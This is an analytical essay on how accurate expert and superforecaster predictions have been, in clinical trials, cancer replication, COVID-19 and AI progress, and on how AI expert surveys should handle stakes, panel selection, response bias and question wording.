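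One argument, called agnosticism, is that nobody can assess optimism objectively. This is fair for an investigator with one trial, since even a well-founded 90% forecast sometimes fails, but not for hundreds of forecasts with known results. Skeptics also argue that researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities, so their answers are hard to interpret. The many answers of exactly 50% give this some support. But confusion alone would probably have made some answers too low, and the average forecast was too high for all three events.

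Benjamin and Kimmelman classify as denialism the claim that oversight cancels out any effects of optimism. About 87% of the trials in the survey of investigators missed their closing dates, even though the survey included only trials with a site or sponsor in places known for effective oversight. Figures from Zakeri and colleagues suggest that fatalists are wrong to say nothing can change the optimism or its effects. Among trials without a significant result, the median ratio of observed to planned effects fell from 1.86 in 1955–2006 to 1.30 in the later period. Among trials with a significant result, it fell from 1.34 to 1.09.

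The remaining argument, that optimism does good, doesn't change the fact that people reading a survey need an accurate number. Perhaps fewer people would start difficult trials if they knew the odds, but optimism that helps a researcher finish a project doesn't help a government decide how to prepare for AI.

### Developers who expected AI to save them time

The best-known AI counterpart to the investigator survey comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks for which developers could use AI.

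The table gives the forecasts and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Using the tools barely changed their minds, perhaps because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. As with the trial investigators, knowing the project helped them compare tasks but not judge the overall effect.

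The outside experts did worse than the developers, although Becker and colleagues told them about the projects and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies and might have had a stake in the answer, but that is less plausible for the economists, who were mostly academics and PhD students. Asking outside experts instead of the developers would therefore not have solved the problem.

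As in the neurology study, many people forecast very few results, in this case a single average slowdown with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. But the forecasts lie far outside that interval, while zero effect lies just outside it. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the slowdown itself.

The slowdown result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks, so the true reduction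 is likely larger.

More recent measurements avoid asking anyone to give up AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to a newer or an older model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covers a monitoring group's analysis, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. The developers who forecast a speedup in early 2025 were wrong about the tools they had then, but such forecasts would be much less wrong today.

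People's reports of their own gains still need checking. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). This may be partly because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

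METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual workers, because it expects their answers to be better grounded. That seems sensible, but nobody has shown that it works. Managers who paid for the tools also have a reason to think they were worth it.

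### The record of AI company leaders

Having a stake in a project doesn't always make people's forecasts much too optimistic. The heads of AI companies have an obvious financial interest in making progress sound fast, but they overestimated it only slightly, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups, including AI experts and superforecasters, had underestimated progress. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was that it would take between six and 18.

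The record is much worse on the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions. In August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, of which one had come true. The failures included predictions for 2025 by three company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would become smarter than any human.

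These assessments conflict less than they appear to. If a leader forecasts something for the end of 2025 and it happens in mid-2026, the forecast is a miss in the ledger, but Todd would count it as close. The survey of trial investigators was also scored strictly, so a trial that closed one day late counted as a failure to close on time. Short delays may therefore explain some of the investigators' very poor score on timing. The ledger also covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people would say in a private survey.

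The leaders see unreleased models and their companies' plans, so it's quite plausible that they know something others don't. But Todd's comparison covers a single period in which AI progressed quickly. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good in such a period, just as investigators who always expect to finish on time would look good if most trials did. Other people's forecasts weren't always far too slow, either. In a survey about benchmark scores for 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that most of the median forecasts were close. The leaders' record is a reason not to dismiss what they say about the next year or two, but it isn't much evidence about whether they are right on AGI in 2040 or on the risk of extinction, where Todd's rule of one to three times the stated period hasn't been tested.

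### What to record about stakes

A survey of AI experts should ask what each respondent stands to gain or lose, preferably before they see the forecasting questions. It should record their employer, any shares in AI companies, their funders, and whether they work on the system or policy in question. It should also ask whether they have already made a public forecast, since changing it might be embarrassing. Safety researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI also have a stake, though it may push their answers in a different direction from those of AI company employees. Confidentiality would reduce the pressure to sound confident in front of colleagues or investors, but it wouldn't correct optimistic forecasts that respondents sincerely believe.

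The survey should then publish separate results for people with and without a stake, using the same questions for both. Leaving insiders out would lose information that only they have. They are the right people to ask about facts, such as how well an unreleased model performs, and perhaps about which of several projects is most likely to succeed. The record of similar projects is a better starting point for predicting when an insider's own project will finish, and the insider should have to give specific reasons for departing from it.

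How far to adjust an insider's answer depends on how accurate similar insiders have been on similar questions, and estimating that takes a fair number of results. The gap between the investigators' forecasts of positive outcomes and the results had a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points. With that much variation, the standard error of the average overestimate would be 15 points for ten unrelated questions and about 5 for 100. Ten questions are enough to detect an overestimate of 59 points, like the one for on-time closure, but not one of 10 points. AI questions are often related, so even more of them would be needed.

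Without such a record, the survey should report the difference between the groups without adjusting their answers. A correction based on clinical trials would lower the probability insiders give to any outcome they want. But if an AI company employee gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, it isn't clear whether to raise or lower that estimate, because the employee may be playing down the danger of the company's product or exaggerating its power.

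## Choosing between subject specialists and practised forecasters

Respondents with no stake in the answer still differ in how well they know the subject. Specialists know details that few other people do. Practised forecasters usually know much less about the subject, but they have a record of giving accurate probabilities on other questions. Several studies have put the same questions to both groups, or to specialists and beginners.

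### Cancer researchers and failed replications

*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) collected forecasts about the first six repeats of mouse experiments by the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which was rerunning published laboratory studies to see whether the results held up. The researchers invited scientists who had cited the original papers or written similar ones, and 138 of these experts took part. They also recruited 58 novices, who were graduate students and postdocs in programs with cancer training.

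On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large as before. None of the five repeats with results available when the paper came out succeeded by either standard. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Cancer researchers were a little more accurate than trainees, but knowing a particular line of research gave them no further advantage. On the three experiments that the trainees forecast, the researchers scored 0.34 and the trainees 0.38 (lower is better). The researchers did slightly worse on experiments close to their own publications, scoring 0.44 on those and 0.38 on the others, though the 95% intervals overlap a little (0.39 to 0.48 and 0.35 to 0.42).

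The scores cannot show which group was better at telling good experiments from bad ones. All five repeats failed, so the Brier score is just the average of the squared forecast probabilities, and the most pessimistic group automatically gets the best score. Answering 66% every time would score 0.44, and answering 62% would score 0.38. If all five repeats had succeeded, those same answers would have scored 0.11 and 0.15, and the specialists would have come out ahead. The study does show that specialists were more optimistic about work in their own area, and that this optimism was mistaken in these five cases.

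Benjamin and colleagues suggest that familiarity may lead people to focus on an experiment's details and neglect how often similar experiments can be reproduced. They cite an already published report that scientists at the drug company Amgen could not reproduce 89% of the preclinical cancer studies they tried. Someone who relied on that report and answered 11% every time would have scored 0.01.

Experts with a higher h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written, gave lower and therefore more accurate forecasts, although the correlation was weak. Experts and novices were about equally confident in their forecasts, and more confident experts tended to score worse. Self-reported confidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing survey panelists.

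### Experts, the public and COVID-19

Experts have a clearer advantage over people with no background in the subject. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in Britain how bad the COVID-19 pandemic would be by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The table gives the median answers. The "numerate public" column covers people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

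| Question | Experts | Numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

Only the number of deaths is an official count. The other outcomes are estimates, but the experts were so much closer on infections and death rates that modest errors in the estimates would not change the ranking.

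The experts' advantage was largest on the worldwide death rate and smallest on the number of UK deaths. Recchia and colleagues point out that early estimates of the death rate already existed, and the experts may have known them. The number of UK deaths depended much more on how the epidemic developed and what the government did, and the typical expert's forecast of it was off by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for the numerate public and 3.8 for the public as a whole.

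Both the experts and the public were overconfident on average. The researchers asked for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges should have contained about three of the four outcomes. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the whole public. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey from March 2020, similarly found that British healthcare workers predicted the pandemic better than other people did, but still inaccurately.

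The April survey used the term "expert" broadly. The researchers recruited experts through social media, and the group included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. A panel of epidemiologists might have done better, but a stricter definition doesn't always matter. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies that compared people with mathematical models in predicting COVID-19. People did better than the models on cases and worse on deaths, whether the researchers counted everyone or only self-described experts.

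Members of the public also differ greatly from practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues say they would not conclude that experts without forecasting training can beat large groups of practised amateurs. They cite a comparison in which users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, did better than infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions.

The modelers were closer on at least one question. In early May 2020, their median forecast for US deaths by the end of the year was 256,000, while the Metaculus median was 197,000. The official count was 379,705. Both groups' 80% ranges contained it, but the Metaculus range was narrower, at 120,000 to 460,000, compared with 118,000 to 1.2 million for the modelers. The Metaculus forecasters might therefore score better under a rule that rewards narrow ranges.

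McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu compared specialists with practised forecasters more directly in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*. In the summer of 2020, they asked 10 specialists in relevant fields and 11 forecasters from the top 1% of Metaculus users to make predictions about COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. When they ranked the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best, the forecasters averaged 0.56 and the specialists 0.48.

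The difference is small, and the published version, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), reports no statistically significant gap in 234 scores from 15 questions. In the earlier analysis of six questions, the specialists' combined forecast was better on the three about dates, and the forecasters' was better on the two about how well vaccines would work. Six questions are too few to read much into this pattern, though one might have expected vaccine specialists to do better on the efficacy questions.

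### Forecasts of a trial of AI help

One randomized trial links the medical and AI records because the treatment it tested was AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, a concern because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

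In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
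| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the forecasts furthest from the result. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

The differences between the groups are less certain than they look in the table. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the group with AI and 0.179 for the group without. For superforecasters against all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also redrew the respondents at random many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. Another set of respondents would therefore probably have produced the same order, but there is a fair chance that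 they would not have.

The trial's result is also uncertain, but not by enough to explain the virologists' error. With four successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% is just above that interval, and the virologists' 40% is far above it.

The ranking changes if we ask how much AI would help. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. In the trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also ran a later analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in the study. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, although the data were also compatible with no benefit. By either figure, the virologists were closer on the relative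 effect of AI. The superforecasters' advantage came from realizing that most beginners would fail with or without it. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters expected.)

The researchers also asked respondents for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 respondents with the most accurate forecasts of the trial, ten of them superforecasters and none virologists, gave a median of 0.18%, a very small difference from the overall median compared with the spread of answers.

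Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median for the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The results probably explain some of the change, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and no comparison group answered again without learning the results.

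Respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the people with AI succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%. A tenfold increase in success with AI raised the median estimate about fourfold. Respondents saw such trials as relevant to the danger, but not as a direct measure of it.

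These conditional answers don't fit the original forecasts well. In the first survey, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median risk estimate was 0.3%, not 0.7%. Medians from different questions need not agree, and the imagined trial involved newer models and a lower success rate without AI. Even so, people may react more strongly to a success rate stated in the question than to the same rate in their own forecast. A survey that asks for conditional forecasts should also ask how likely each condition is, so that researchers can check whether each person's answers are consistent.

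After seeing the results, respondents expected that only 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts imply slow progress and may be an overreaction to one trial of models that are now well out of date.

### The first results of the XPT

Forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial and too little in the XPT. An important difference is that the trial measured what beginners could do with AI, while most XPT questions were about the scores of AI models working alone.

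The 38 XPT questions with known outcomes covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. On four of them, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. Three concern the language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerns a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

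| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' product would be about 65 times as large as the superforecasters'. But the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. If we count these four as a single surprise, the experts gave it only about 2.5 times as much probability, which is much weaker evidence in their favor.

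The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment of 2021 to 2023 gave a similar result. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The specialists may have learned faster because they understood why the earlier forecasts had failed. People in general have also become less surprised by AI. In the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyze, most of the median forecasts were close to the actual results.

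The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology in general, or about their own fields. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

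Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This matches the pandemic survey, in which some knowledge of the subject helped considerably.

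The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the largest gap between the groups. For someone with a fixed budget, collecting enough forecasts to combine therefore matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The combined forecasts may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that they were better than extending the trend.

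The institute also checked whether participants with more accurate short-term forecasts had different views about long-term dangers, since a difference would give readers some reason to trust one side. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A small link between forecasting skill and views on risk could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so the study could easily miss a correlation of that size. For now, though, nobody can use the XPT's scores to argue that either the worried or the unworried participants are more reliable about 2100.

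More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It would be a serious failure for the superforecasters if he has, but otherwise we would learn little, since both groups expected that he wouldn't.

### The case for a mixed panel

A survey about AI should recruit both subject specialists and superforecasters. The medical record doesn't support surveying only the people closest to the subject. Virologists were poor at predicting how beginners would do at laboratory work, and cancer researchers were most optimistic about the experiments nearest their own. But these results don't support replacing specialists with superforecasters, whose forecasts of AI progress were less accurate than the specialists'.

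The vaccine study gives some direct support for combining the two groups. McAndrew and colleagues combined forecasts within each group, then across both. The mixed forecast was better than the median individual forecast on five of the six questions, while each single-group forecast was better on three. The mixed forecast was never the most accurate, but it was more consistent, which should matter to a survey designer who doesn't know in advance which group will be wrong.

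The survey should report results for specialists and superforecasters separately, as it should for people who have a stake in the answer. Otherwise a change in the number of superforecasters could look like a change in expert opinion. The survey should also define "expert" for each topic. A machine learning researcher is a specialist on benchmark scores but not on pandemics or labor markets, so a question about AI and biological weapons should go to biologists, AI researchers and people who have watched beginners use AI tools.

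It is too early to give either group's answers more weight on AI questions. The evidence for favouring AI researchers comes mainly from a few closely related tests, and the evidence for favouring superforecasters comes mainly from one small trial. Survey designers could reconsider as more questions are settled, comparing the groups' accuracy separately for each type of question.

### Who answers the survey

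Unlike a small mixed panel, ESPAI invites as many AI researchers as possible and doesn't select for forecasting skill. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, gives response rates of 21% for 2016 and 17% for 2022, when the survey covered only two conferences.

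A response rate of 15% is not unusually low. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for a survey with so many invitations, and a similar survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. The results could still be misleading if, as critics say, researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply. That would inflate the survey's best-known finding, a median of at least 5% for the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad.

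AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that selection bias had little effect on its survey's results. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. It offered payment, which attracts people with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people left when they came to the questions about extinction. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if these respondents gave the highest estimates of risk, removing all of them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%.

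The best evidence against the claim that the result came from people who joined the survey because they were already very worried about AI risk is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little." These respondents are unlikely to have joined because of the subject. But the 5% figure also depends heavily on them, which makes it better evidence about opinion among AI researchers than about the risk.

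The comparison doesn't rule out a more general difference in who replies. Someone can be mildly concerned about AI risk without having thought much about it, and someone else can ignore the invitation because speculation about the future seems pointless. Suppose 55% of respondents gave an answer of 5% or more, and researchers with such views were twice as likely to reply as the others. Then about 38% of all invited researchers would hold such views, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. The two response rates would be about 22% and 11%, which isn't an absurd difference.

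AI Impacts did find smaller differences in who replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would make the survey's result too low. Nobody has measured how often people with high estimates of risk reply compared with people with low estimates, and that difference matters most.

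The cancer replication study shows why it helps to compare the experts who answer a survey with those who don't. About 6% of the invited experts took part, and their average h-index was 25.6, compared with 32.4 in a sample of those who did not. Since experts with a higher h-index gave more accurate forecasts, the study may have slightly underestimated how accurately cancer researchers forecast.

A stronger check for ESPAI would be to choose a few hundred people at random from those who ignored the invitation and offer them much more money to answer a few questions. If 200 of them replied, the standard error for the share giving a risk of 5% or more would be about 3.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to detect the difference in the example above, if most of those chosen took part.

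## Wording the question

Even a well-chosen panel will give different answers to differently worded questions. Researchers can measure these framing effects by assigning wordings at random, as ESPAI does, or by asking the same people about one event in two ways.

### Statistical significance and effect size

In the study of repeated mouse experiments, Benjamin and colleagues asked cancer researchers to forecast whether each repeat would find a statistically significant effect and whether the effect would be at least as large as the original. None of the five completed repeats did either, but the two sets of forecasts scored very differently.

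| | Statistical significance | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 75% | 50% |
| Forecasts on the correct side of 50% | 20% | 64% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Experts who scored better than 0.25 | 4% | 30% |

The second row leaves out answers of exactly 50%. These experts look badly overconfident if judged only by their significance forecasts, but their effect-size forecasts look about as good as always answering 50%.

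The effect-size question probably didn't improve the experts' judgment, though. If the original experiment measured a real effect without exaggerating it, an exact repeat would, by chance, find a larger effect about half the time and a smaller one the other half. A person who trusted the original completely would answer about 50% on effect size, and perhaps 80% or 90% on significance if the repeat was large enough. The lower effect-size forecasts scored better because every repeat failed, but they don't show that the experts doubted the originals.

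Benjamin and colleagues also asked about an imaginary perfect repeat of a reproducible finding. Of the experts, 56% gave the real repeat a lower chance of matching the original effect than the perfect one, which makes sense, and 17% gave both the same chance. The other 27% or so gave the real repeat a higher chance, which is hard to justify, so some of them probably misunderstood one of the questions. AI surveys could include similar checks, since one extra question is enough to reveal this kind of confusion.

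### What an answer of 50% means

The most common effect-size forecast was 50%, and experts with little confidence in their answers gave it more often. Some of them probably meant "I don't know" rather than "as likely as not." A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score under either meaning, but some other scoring rules give odd results for forecasts of 50%.

In the American study of 263 cancer patients, oncologists chose each patient's chance of surviving two years from seven options between 0% and 100%. According to the review by Chu and colleagues, a forecast counted as accurate if it was within 0.49 of the result, which was 1 if the patient lived two years and 0 if not. An answer of 50% is 0.5 away from both, so it always counted as an error, too pessimistic if the patient lived and too optimistic if the patient died. Some of the answers counted as pessimistic may therefore have come from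 oncologists who were undecided.

People also round their answers, as nearly all the lead investigators of clinical trials did. This hardly matters for events with moderate probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 10% adds at most 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score. But someone who believes a risk is 0.3% and answers only in multiples of five has to either call the event impossible by answering 0% or overstate the risk by a factor of about 17 by answering 5%.

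### Three ways to ask about survival

Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live, give the probability of survival to a given date, or answer a yes-or-no question. The best-known yes-or-no question is the Surprise Question, in which doctors ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next 6 to 12 months. The table uses figures from Chu and colleagues' review.

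| Format | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact length of time | 222 in an American hospital | 0.58 at 30 days |
| Range of times | 463 in the UK | 0.71 at one month |
| Range of times | 334 in Italy | 0.76 to 0.78 at 30 days |
| Probability | 263 American outpatients | 0.81 at two years |
| Surprise Question | Cancer patients in several studies | 0.81 |

The last figure is the AUC, which for a yes-or-no forecast is the average of two percentages. Of the patients who died, 77.1% were ones whose death doctors had said would not surprise them, and of those who survived, 84.3% were ones whose death doctors had said would surprise them.

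Exact times look like the worst format, but the patients and time periods also differed. Ranking patients is easier when some are much sicker than others.

One study did ask for both survival times and probabilities of survival for the same patients, all in a palliative care unit. The researchers counted a survival time as accurate if the error was less than a third. They counted a probability of surviving the next 24 or 48 hours as accurate if it was 70% or more and the patient survived, or 30% or less and the patient died. They concluded that the probabilities were more accurate.

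However, the test for the probabilities was much easier. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with 14 days to live a 90% chance of surviving the next 24 hours, and repeats this every day. The forecast will be right on 13 days out of 14, although the doctor has shown no ability to predict when the patient will die. This may also explain why the probabilities became less accurate in the last two weeks of life while the time estimates did not. A fair comparison would convert both kinds of answer into probabilities of the same event and compare their Brier scores.

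The Surprise Question has a different problem, because people can be unsurprised by something they don't expect. Of the cancer patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, slightly fewer than half died. The question still helped identify patients who were unlikely to die soon, since about 92% of those whose deaths would have surprised their doctors survived. ESPAI's questions about how much concern various AI scenarios deserve are also ambiguous. "Substantial concern" could mean a 50% chance of something bad or a 1% chance of something terrible, so nobody can score the answers.

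### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI also asks about time in two formats, but assigns them at random. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (fixed-probability questions). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-year questions). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

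The survey's forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), its term for machines that can do everything better than people, depended on the question format. In the fixed-probability group, which was asked when HLMI would reach a given probability, the 50% point was 17 years away, or about 2040. In the fixed-year group, which was asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, it was 34 years away, or about 2057. The two formats should produce the same forecast, since someone who expects a milestone to have a 50% chance in 20 years should answer 50% when asked about 20 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

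The numbers in a question may influence people by suggesting which answers are reasonable. Asking how likely a milestone is within 50 years implies that it might take that long, while asking when it will be 90% likely implies that it will probably happen at some point. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. XPT participants underestimated AI progress, which is a weak reason to favor the earlier dates. A better test would be to score both formats on the survey's 39 narrower tasks as AI systems achieve them.

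The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The two surveys can still be compared because they used the same formats. Even the fixed-year group in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined result for 2022, which was 37 years away. A repeated survey should therefore keep its old wording, even if its designers think of better wording, and test the new version on a separate random group.

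### Tasks and occupations

The largest framing effect in ESPAI comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

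| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round of its survey and has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle.

The two dates ought to be close together, and if anything FAOL should come first. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The reverse isn't true, because people do many things that are nobody's job. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but in the 2023 answers it comes 69 years later. Coordinating the tasks in a job and dealing with surprises are also tasks, so they don't justify a later date for FAOL.

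The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have such capable AI and leave it unused for generations. Even if they do, their answers are inconsistent, because FAOL requires only that the machines could be built, not that anyone uses them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review, describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment," which contradicts the survey's instructions. Busy respondents may have made the same mistake.

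The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the FAOL question did not. This difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption fairly likely. For example, if they gave FAOL an 80% chance by 2116 without disruption and no chance with it, they would have to put the probability of disruption at 37.5% to bring the overall chance down to 50%. Respondents who got the FAOL question had also just considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs hardest to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

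A future survey could find out by independently varying the definition, the assumption about science, and the questions about specific jobs, which makes eight versions. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, enough for about 310 per version.

Some analysts combine the two results instead. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a combined forecast of a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This keeps the less convenient answer, but it produces a forecast for an event that no respondent was asked about. Until someone explains the gap between the two results, it is better to publish both dates.

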